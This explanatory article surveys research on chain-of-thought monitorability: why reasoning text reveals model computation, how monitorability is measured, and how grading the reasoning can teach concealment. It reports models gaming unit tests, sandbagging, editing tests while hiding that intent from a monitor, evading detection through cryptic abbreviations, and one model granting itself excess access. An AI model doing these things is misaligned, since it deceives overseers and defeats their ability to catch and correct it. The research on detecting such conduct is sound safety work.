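# Training methods that preserve or erode faithful chain-of-thought, and the competitive pressure on AI labs to erode it

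## What a chain of thought is and why it can be informative

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text an AI model writes for itself before it answers a question or takes an action. For example, a model may write out the running totals for a hard sum, or list the likely faults in a broken program and try them one by one. The practice began as a way to get better answers, and it worked. Hashim (2026) credits it with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the past two years in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

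The chain of thought also turned out to be useful for oversight. Because the text is mostly in ordinary language, a person or a second AI model can read it and may notice that the first model plans to cheat at its task or deceive someone. Researchers call such a reader a monitor. How much a monitor can learn depends on how closely the text reflects the computation behind the answer, which in turn depends on how developers build and train the model.

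### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the text is complete. The question, chain of thought and answer are all part of the same sequence, and the model produces the chain of thought in the same way it produces the answer.

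The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. A pretrained model can already write a chain of thought when asked, and the instruction "let's think step by step" alone tends to improve its answers.

Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering, usually through reinforcement learning. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes a chain of thought followed by an answer, which a program then checks. If the answer is right, training makes the whole sequence of tokens that led to it more probable; if it is wrong, training makes that sequence less probable. Over many problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as trying a second method or checking a step, become more common, even though nobody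 has described them to the model.

This is outcome-based training, in which the reward depends only on the final result. Process-based training also rewards or penalises the reasoning steps, for example to make them valid, shorter or free of offensive content. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several competing AI companies, warns that shaping the text in this way may make it a worse record of how the model reaches its decisions. Under purely outcome-based training, the paper points out, the chain of thought is much like the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way, in that it only has to help produce the final result. It may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The reasoning that an ordinary chatbot writes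 out on request is likely to be less informative, because its developers have trained everything it writes to look helpful and harmless.

### Faithful, legible, monitorable

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B. A researcher asks the same question again, but first adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours C. The model writes several clear paragraphs of argument, arrives at C, and never mentions the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this kind of test. The hint always points to an option the model had not chosen before, and the test counts only cases where the model switches to that option, so the hint probably caused the switch.

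That chain of thought is legible, meaning that a reader can follow it easily. Faithfulness is how far the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and this text does not look faithful because it omits what changed the answer. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The paragraphs about C would be enough for a monitor that only had to check whether the model was working on the question at all, but they would not help one checking for undue deference to authority.

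A chain of thought can also have one of these properties without the others. One written in a private shorthand could be perfectly faithful but nearly useless to a human reader. An incomplete one can still be enough for a monitor. If a model writes "Let's hack" and leaves out most of the details, the monitor can still detect that the model intends to hack.

There is some dispute about what the hint example shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the text for a mention can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint might act. It might produce one plainly bad step, or it might bias each sentence slightly, so that the bias accumulates without ever being stated. In the second case, the written reasoning does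 lead the model to C, but a reader still can't tell from it that the professor's hint influenced the answer. For oversight, monitorability therefore matters most, and faithfulness matters largely as a means to it, though both are hard to measure.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for expecting a chain of thought to be informative. On some tasks a model cannot succeed without writing out its reasoning (necessity), and models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to (propensity).

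The necessity argument depends on how the transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes in numbers from earlier positions in the text at the same level of the stack, and then a small network transforms the result. After the top layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

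Information in the model can therefore move up from one layer to the next and across from earlier positions to later ones, but not down. If the model works out something useful at the top layer, no layer is left to build on it. Attention does not help, because later positions can only read the result at the layer it has already reached. The result can return to the first layer only by becoming a token. The software adds that token to the sequence, and the next pass reads it in at the first layer, so every layer can then build on it.

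Suppose a model has to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some fixed large number, and repeat this 500 times. For suitable choices of numbers, nobody knows a shortcut, so the model must do the squarings one after another. If it has 100 layers and needs two per squaring, it can do only 50 squarings in a single pass. But if it writes down the result, it can continue from there and finish all 500 in ten rounds of 50.

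In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested small transformers on three tasks that theorists believe must be done step by step: repeated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating logic circuits. The models succeeded with only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but needed many layers or failed without one. For contrast, the researchers also tested modular addition, which can be split into parts and computed in parallel. Shallow transformers can do it without a chain of thought.

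They also proved a general result about transformers whose number of layers and numerical precision stay fixed as the input grows. Without written steps, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, the class of functions that logic circuits of constant depth and modest size can compute. With T written steps and a modest increase in the width of its internal lists, it can compute anything that a logic circuit of T gates can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model is still limited to AC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic chain adds little power, but that a chain that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

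These theorems describe idealised models. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on real ones. Their opaque serial depth is the longest run of computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. For the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of

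11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

elementary operations, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. So filling the entire context with text adds only 340 operations to the longest hidden run, whereas each token the model writes opens up another full pass. The bound applies to operations that must follow one another. Within a single pass a transformer also does a vast amount of work in parallel, and none of that is visible in the text.

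None of this shows that a person can read what passes through the tokens, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings. But models learn their tokens by imitating human writing during pretraining, so by default they use them much as people do. Korbak and colleagues call this a natural language prior, and their argument for necessity depends on it as much as on the model's layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the prior weakens as other incentives enter training. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards text for being useful, whether or not anyone can follow it. It has so far shaped chains of thought less than pretraining has, but they think a large increase in its scale could change that. They treat coherent-looking text only as a sanity check.

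### Thinking aloud without having to

Models may not have needed to write down the reasoning behind much of the misbehavior that monitors have caught. When models exploit a flaw in their scoring or follow malicious instructions planted on a web page, they often write in the chain of thought that they are doing so, even though many of these acts look simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much comes from their tendency to do so.

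The tendency has some support from experiments on CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when asked. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across leading reasoning models. A model that cannot keep something out of its reasoning when asked would presumably also struggle to do so for its own purposes. This is an inference, though, and a model might control its reasoning in one setting but not in another.

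### Where the two reasons give way

A model needs to write out its reasoning, where a monitor can read it, only when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing, and that threshold shifts as models improve. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. (The figures come from a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).) Student time is a rough guide to serial depth, since a model may recall or do in parallel what a student does in sequence. Either way, the model needs to write down less of the work that a monitor would check.

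The need to reason in text also leaves gaps that would exist even if models stopped improving. Some harmful acts take very little reasoning, especially once an agent has access to important systems. A hard task can also include a harmful step that is easy. For example, a model might write out pages of honest engineering reasoning because the task requires it, but decide to insert a flaw without writing that decision down. Design changes can remove the need for text altogether by letting a model carry long reasoning in its internal activations.

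Propensity is weaker still, because nothing in the architecture enforces it. A model may learn to detect that someone reads its reasoning, or a penalty on length may teach it to skip steps. 凤凰网科技 also reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when AISI told them to, though they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

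Ordinary improvements to models push in this direction, which is awkward for developers. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better text prediction and certain architecture changes let models do more without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make the chain of thought more controllable. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Both reasons therefore hold only to a degree, which depends largely on choices in training and design.

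### The joint position paper of July 2025

That was already the main warning of Korbak and colleagues, whose subtitle calls monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity". The paper's 41 authors are an unusual group that includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as people from AISI, universities, and independent safety groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the four outside endorsers. The authors wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

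They mainly recommend that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Developers would build good tests of it, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and weigh the scores when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

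The paper does not propose a ban. It says a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in how well the model's aims match what people want, and that a rigid promise to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods. It also does not recommend showing the reasoning to users, since companies might then feel pressure to train it to look safe.

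In September 2026, two of the authors disagreed publicly about a press report that Astra used a design letting a model do more of its thinking without writing. Hashim recounts that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company cared deeply about monitorability and had kept the depth of the model's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki had co-written the request that developers evaluate and report monitorability.

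## How faithfulness and monitorability are measured

To report monitorability, as the position paper recommends, developers need a way to measure it. When the paper appeared, few tests existed, and their methods varied. Several later studies build on a set of evaluations and a scoring method that OpenAI published in December 2025.

### Why faithfulness has no direct test

To check directly whether a chain of thought is faithful, a researcher would need a second, reliable account of how the model reached its answer. The activations contain everything the model computed, but nobody can yet turn them into a list of reasons. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, add that better tools would not be enough, because someone would still have to decide which influences count. Listing every influence would mean copying out the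 whole computation, so a usable chain of thought can mention only the key ones, and there is no agreed definition of which ones are key.

A monitor also doesn't need full faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model doing long multiplication, which may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4 without preventing a monitor that can do basic multiplication from following the reasoning. They therefore ask the narrower question of whether a monitor can predict one particular fact about the model's behaviour.

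The narrower question is more practical to study because researchers can pick a fact they can establish without reading the chain of thought, then check whether the monitor gets it right.

### Three ways to set a monitor a question

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), whose full paper is titled *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments. Some tasks give a model an incentive to lie or cheat, some test for bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and some involve no misbehaviour. The evaluations fall into three kinds, based on how the researchers know the right answer. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis reran six of the evaluations and describe the tasks in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026).

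In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the input and check whether the model's behaviour changes. One task uses WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. The model answers each question many times, with and without an added instruction that gives it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately answer wrongly. If wrong answers are more common with the instruction, the instruction caused the increase, and a monitor should find signs of its influence in the chain of thought. The test with the Stanford professor's hint works the same way.

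Process evaluations use problems that have only a few routes to a solution. For a set of physics questions, experts listed the theorems each route requires. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought and names the theorems the model applied. It succeeds if it names every theorem on at least one route. The test includes only questions the model answered correctly, on the assumption that it took one of the listed routes to get there. But if the model guessed the answer or found a route the experts had missed, the test will count the chain of thought as uninformative even though it may be informative.

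In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor predicts something about the model's final response. In a task called Flaky Tools, for example, the model has to answer a question about a chart, but the researchers have removed the image. The model can admit that it sees no chart or answer as if it did. The monitor predicts which it will do from the chain of thought, without seeing the answer, and a separate grader reads the answer to determine what the model did.

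Only the intervention tests are designed to find out why a model did something. This matters for a behaviour like sandbagging, where the wrong answers are harmless in themselves and the concern is why the model gave them.

### The score

A monitor can fail by missing misbehaviour or by raising false alarms. OpenAI's main score, called g-mean2, covers both:

g-mean2 = true positive rate × true negative rate

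The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. (The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. Squaring it removes the root, hence the name.)

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. If a monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs and clears 80 of the honest ones, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheating run but clears no honest ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, although it would be right 95% of the time if only 5% of runs involved cheating. Flagging at random can score at most 0.25.

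A monitor with a respectable score can still be hard to use. If a model cheats in 10 of 10,000 runs, the monitor that scored 0.72 will catch 9 of those 10 but also flag 1,998 honest runs.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody knows which individual runs the intervention affected. Say that a model gives a certain wrong answer in 30% of runs without the sandbagging instruction and in 80% with it. Out of 100 runs with the instruction there are then 80 wrong answers, of which about 30 would have happened anyway. The instruction must account for at least the other 50, so the smallest share it can be responsible for is

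(0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.625

If the monitor reports sandbagging in half of the 80 runs, its true positive rate is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, with rates capped at 1. This method can overstate how much sandbagging the monitor catches, because the instruction may well have influenced some of the other 30 wrong answers too.

The true negative rate is harder still to establish. Bürger and colleagues point out that when the model gives some other answer, the intervention may still have influenced it. They therefore report only the true positive rate, as does *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). This avoids relying on doubtful labels, but it gives a perfect score to a monitor that flags everything, which g-mean2 was designed to prevent. It also means that a "monitorability score" can measure different things in different papers.

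### What OpenAI found

Most of the leading reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI tested its own models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, and three from other developers that make the full chain of thought available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. The one marked exception was Scruples, which tests whether a model bends its moral judgements to suit the user, and where monitorability was very low.

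Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, possibly because there was more to read. The researchers therefore tried to get more text by asking each model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", with its earlier reasoning still in view. Monitors did better with these follow-ups, especially where the model had first reasoned only briefly. Most of the gain came from the new chain of thought. Monitors improved less when they saw only the model's reply to the follow-up, so the models apparently revealed less in their replies than in their reasoning. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

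Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and monitors did better when they reasoned for longer. In a comparison where monitors observed OpenAI's o4-mini, extra reasoning improved their performance faster when they could read its chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, using reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems for all of them. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, which leaves more room for reasoning it doesn't write down. Larger models are also more capable, so to separate the two effects, the researchers compared models at equal capability, measured by average success on three standard tests, and let each model reason for different lengths of time.

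OpenAI researchers found that a developer who plans to run a large model with little reasoning could often run a smaller one with more reasoning instead. The smaller model would be about as capable and noticeably easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power and might do slightly worse at the task. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The estimate leaves out the longer wait for an answer, which for some products would matter more than the extra computing power. It also rests on a single training run for each model size, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

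The study tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI concluded that training at that scale did not materially degrade monitorability, but noted that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might give different results.

One evaluation had seemed to contradict this, because its sandbagging score fell late in one of the training runs, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. They had run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and the original method kept every question with a positive measured effect. By chance, that would include about half of the questions on which the intervention had no effect. As training went on, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, so more of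 its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging in the chain of thought for a monitor to find.

OpenAI's corrected method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and computes the score from the rest. To count as real, the effect must exceed 1.96 times its standard error. Using the same runs for both steps would favour questions where luck had exaggerated the effect. After about step 600, fewer than a tenth of the questions passed, so OpenAI no longer reports a sandbagging score for that part of the run. The evidence of a drop is gone, but there is also no evidence of stability for sandbagging late in training. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* still averages over every question with a positive measured effect, so its scores are open to the same kind of error.

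### Testing whether a model can control its reasoning

These evaluations show what a chain of thought reveals under test conditions, but a model that wanted to evade a monitor might write something else if it could. Testing for this directly is difficult because it requires a model that already pursues bad goals and has reason to hide them, so researchers use CoT controllability as a stand-in.

In a March 2026 study, OpenAI used a test called CoT-Control to measure how well models can control their chains of thought. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid a word that the problem calls for, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

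OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The same models followed such instructions far better in their final answers. They had not misunderstood the instructions, since they often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking one and then kept breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised compliance only slightly. An automated search for more effective prompts also helped, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction.

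Among open models, larger ones had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Control fell as models reasoned for longer, and in one small model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI considered these results good news for monitoring and said that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. It also said that it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. Scores were already rising. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), a research note for the evaluation group METR, reports 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and newer models have scored higher still.

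A low score may also understate what a model could do. Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control, whose instructions mostly differed from those in the training examples, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but such light training probably brought out an ability the models already had. The note does not show that the training made the models harder to monitor.

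Van Deventer and colleagues found that many of the failures occur because some models nearly always begin their reasoning with the same word. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gives "Okay" a probability of more than 99% as its first token, even when an instruction rules it out, such as one to write in capitals. After that opening, it tends to continue in its usual style. Average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% when the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, and to 49% when they also put an example of compliant reasoning in the prompt.

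This weakens the reassurance OpenAI drew from the test, because a model could leave a plan out of its reasoning, or add a false justification halfway through, without changing its first word. However, starting the model off with compliant text did little to help it omit a particular word, and omission is probably the closest of these tasks to real concealment.

The same researchers compared 12 models to check whether more controllable models are less monitorable. On the physics questions, models that were better at adding text or changing its style were easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at omitting a word were harder to monitor (−0.55). Other evaluations gave weaker or mixed results. These correlations can't establish much, because there were only 12 models and nearly all of them scored close to the top or the bottom on several tests. But they do suggest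 that developers should report the omission tasks separately instead of relying on an average over all the instructions.

### Testing what a model can do without writing

The other proxy is no-CoT capability, what a model can do without writing any reasoning. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can make the model answer immediately and read off the probability it gives to each option. They can also rate problems by how long a skilled person needs to solve them, as AISI did in its mathematics tests, and find the model's no-CoT time horizon, the point at which it stops succeeding reliably. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) urges all leading labs to follow OpenAI in publishing how this time horizon changes as their pretrained models improve.

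A model can need a chain of thought to complete a task and still leave out factors that influenced its answer. Bürger and colleagues tested for this in four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, using difficult tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details and laboratory results. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. Among correct diagnoses that met this condition, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19%, and another clinical attribute had influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the chains of thought.

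The attribute could probably influence the model's answer without the model writing anything about it, as with a flaw slipped into honest engineering work. For instance, a model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass that leaves no written trace. An attribute can also slightly bias many written steps, and monitors missed influences in a setting designed to capture that as well. The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable when a model needs many consecutive steps to work out what the monitor is looking for. An earlier Google DeepMind experiment, which probably met that condition, found almost perfect monitorability, but the researchers' own experiments did not reach that level.

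A safety case based on what a model can do without chain-of-thought would therefore need a separate test of the harmful part of a task, and even that test would not measure propensity.

### Misbehaviour nobody thought to test for

Every test described here starts with a behaviour that a researcher chose in advance. A high score for detecting sandbagging is little evidence that the same monitor would notice an agent copying passwords for later use, and OpenAI says that many properties remain untested. No test has labels for misbehaviour that nobody has imagined, so a monitor can miss it without lowering its score. The controllability tests have a similar gap, because a model may be able to shape its reasoning in ways that the suite's instructions don't cover.

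The test settings are also artificial, and models increasingly recognise them. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, which leaves the monitor with no misbehaviour to catch. The same problem arises when a model's behaviour really improves, as in the sandbagging evaluation, where the model stopped sandbagging. Researchers can then use the neutral tasks, such as naming the theorems in a physics solution, but nobody yet knows how well results on those tasks predict whether a monitor would catch a real failure.

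## What happens when the reasoning itself is graded

Developers who can read a model's chain of thought can also grade it. For example, they might penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, hoping it will also stop cheating. In experiments with this kind of direct pressure, some models learned to hide what they were doing, while others kept reasoning openly under seemingly similar pressure. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting, before any training, which outcome will occur.

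### When one reward works against another

The framework splits the reward for each run into two parts:

total reward = output reward + CoT reward

The output reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The CoT reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought, and might be a penalty from a monitor that reads it. The model can earn the CoT reward just by writing text that scores well, but to earn the output reward it has to carry out whatever computation produces the result.

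The reward on a model's chain of thought (CoT) conflicts with the reward on its output if a CoT that scores well cannot describe the computation that makes the output score well. Suppose a coding task is too hard for the model, but the tests are easy to pass without solving it, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating in the CoT. The model can then earn the full reward only by cheating on the tests and leaving that out of its CoT.

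Rewards are orthogonal if some text can earn the CoT reward and still describe the computation accurately. For example, a developer might reward a model for reasoning entirely in capital letters. The model can still write in capitals that it is going to hack the tests, so the reward doesn't make its reasoning harder to monitor.

When the CoT and outcome rewards are aligned, the computation a model must do to write a high-scoring CoT also improves its result. Penalising invalid steps in a proof is meant to work this way, since a model that has to write valid steps is more likely to reach a correct answer.

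These categories describe a pair of rewards, so the same CoT reward can be harmless in one task and damaging in another. In the coding example, if only honest solutions could pass the tests, the monitor's penalty wouldn't conflict with the reward for passing them, because the model could describe its solution freely. Developers who don't know about a flaw in the task may therefore misjudge a penalty.

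The DeepMind researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model has to follow a series of coin flips and report how the coin ends up, while a monitor tries to tell whether the model is reasoning about coins. Without a length penalty, the model might write that the coin is now tails, still tails, and now heads. Under a strong penalty, it might track the same states by writing only "t t h". Those letters still help the model, but a reader can't tell from them alone whether they stand for coins or something else. The penalty conflicts with the output reward because text short enough to score well leaves no room to explain what it refers to. In the experiment, the model did resort to ambiguous abbreviations, which made its chain of thought illegible even though it may have remained faithful.

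In the other task, the model had to insert a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness, into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt and its weights stay the same.

The framework predicted the results well. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, apparently because models have a strong tendency to reason openly. Some earlier experiments may therefore have found no hiding because they applied the wrong kind of pressure, or too little of it.

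The evidence for aligned rewards comes from only two tasks and is weaker than the theory. The framework predicts that these rewards improve monitorability, but the main finding was that they did not reduce it. The framework also assumes that the chain of thought is transparent to begin with, and it mainly concerns computation that the model has to carry out in text. It would not help with influences that never reach the text, such as the patient's sex in the diagnosis experiments of Bürger and colleagues.

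### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

The best-known example of conflicting rewards came a year before the framework. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI used a monitor to watch one model during training and when it made another model's reward depend on the monitor's verdict.

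OpenAI's researchers at first only watched as they trained what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks. In each task, the model had to add a feature to a small body of code so that it passed all its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. The model found that it could pass without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped. Training rewarded these tricks like any other success, and they soon spread to nearly every task.

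The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, given a simple prompt to look for cheating. It caught 95% of the runs that used either trick when it could read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, but only 60% from the actions and outputs alone. The difference was larger for ending the program early, where the rates were 93% and 40%. Reading the reasoning barely increased the share of false alarms. About 77% of the runs it flagged contained one of the two tricks, against 81% for the monitor without the reasoning, and some of the other flagged runs probably contained other kinds of cheating.

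The researchers could calculate these rates because a plain text search could find the two tricks once they knew about them. The 95% therefore applies to simple and very common cheating. The monitor also caught rarer tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected answers from the test files. The researchers found few tricks that it missed, but they had not searched systematically.

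For the second part, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks they had deliberately made easy to cheat on. The model could edit the unit tests, although they had told it not to. To detect cheating without relying on the chain of thought, they ran each solution against the original tests and counted it as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought.

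With an ordinary reward for passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, and did so openly. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained a model that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not set off the monitor.

Early in training, the penalised model wrote more honest solutions than the ordinary one and cheated no more often. Later it still cheated less than the ordinary model, but at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code and which files to check, then edited a test so that it would pass anyway.

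The reward explains much of this, because it is the same for an honest solution and for a cheat that the model never mentions. When the model can't find an honest solution, it can get that reward only by cheating without mentioning it, so training makes silent cheating more common.

Ideally a developer would stop training after the penalty has helped but before the model begins hiding its cheating. Baker and colleagues could see roughly where that point was because they had a separate test for cheating. On most real tasks a developer has no such test and would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, which would look like success even if the model was still cheating.

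They also tried keeping the monitor out of training and using it to screen finished work. For each task, the model wrote up to 32 solutions, and the researchers kept the first one the monitor accepted. With the ordinary model, few of the accepted solutions were cheats, but by midway through training, often none of its 32 attempts was accepted. Generating so many attempts takes a lot of compute, though the developer at least learns that the model is cheating. Screening made almost no difference with the penalised model. About a quarter of the way through training, the number of cheats among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly.

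The experiment has clear limits. The cheating was very simple, and the model could hide it only because the monitor did not see its actions. A monitor that could see the edits to the tests would have detected the cheating much more easily. More elaborate cheating may also need written reasoning, which would make it harder to conceal, though Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. The DeepMind experiments make the result more convincing because they showed the same loss of monitorability in different tasks.

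### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Baker and colleagues concluded that it may be safer to leave the chain of thought unrestricted and use it for monitoring. OpenAI has since had a policy against directly grading its reasoning models' chains of thought, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Labs that follow such a rule give up the early gains seen in the experiment, and this loss is a monitorability tax.

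Developers have other reasons to grade reasoning. A company that shows the chain of thought to users will want the text to follow its content rules. For instance, a model asked how to make a dangerous chemical might recall some of the details before deciding to refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model write a summary for users, so that nobody has to train the original text to look acceptable. They doubt that developers can as easily replace the gains in capability or the savings from shorter reasoning.

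The norm is also not clear-cut, because a monitor's findings can influence training in other ways. OpenAI used its monitor's alerts to find and repair flaws in the training tasks. This is much gentler than a penalty, but it still favors exploiting flaws silently, since staff repair the flaws that the model talks about exploiting and leave the ones it exploits without comment. The researchers had found no evidence that this had any effect.

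Anthropic describes its rules for this problem in an April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. It does not train directly against its monitors and reserves them for testing. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff look for the cause and build a small separate test that reproduces the problem. They then train on data that differs from both that test and the situation in which they first saw the problem.

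Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes overstepped to finish a task, for example by giving themselves more access than they should have had. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour and offered no reward for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain in those tasks from misbehaving, whether openly or covertly. The DeepMind framework also suggests removing the reward that causes the conflict.

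Anthropic made one deliberate exception to its rule. For some supervised training, in which a model imitates example transcripts, the company filtered transcripts from earlier models using filters that had access to the chain of thought. A model can still learn from the filtered transcripts which kinds of reasoning to leave out, even though a filter is not a reward.

### The older case for grading each step

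Before reasoning models arrived, safety researchers often argued that developers should grade the reasoning more. As Baker and colleagues recount, process-based training was supposed to correct two faults of outcome-based training, which rewards both successful cheating and correct answers reached by bad reasoning. If a model made two sign errors in an equation that cancelled out, outcome-based training would reinforce both, whereas a grader that checks each line would catch the first. Studies had mixed results on whether process-based training made models more capable, but generally found that it made them safer and easier to understand. The research organisation Ought called the approach "safety by construction".

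Baker and colleagues answer that penalising suspicious thoughts is a form of process-based training, and that it made the reasoning less informative in their experiment. The older argument assumed that checking the written steps means checking how the model reached its answer. Grading the steps makes that assumption less reliable, because training then favours steps that score well, whether or not the model follows them.

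There is still a case for grading reasoning steps. The DeepMind researchers consider it a likely example of aligned rewards, because rewarding sound derivations pushes the model to reason soundly and write that reasoning down. Baker and colleagues do not rule it out either. They suggest that developers could grade part of the chain of thought and leave the rest ungraded, and their own penalty did help at first.

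The case for process-based training is much stronger for grading whether steps are valid than for grading whether a model intends to cheat. A grader can often tell from the text of a proof whether each step follows from the one before, so a model cannot easily earn the reward without doing the work. But no grader can rule out an intention to cheat from the text alone, because an honest model and one that hides its plans may write the same words. Even grading validity can go wrong if the grader accepts steps that merely sound right.

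### Graded by accident

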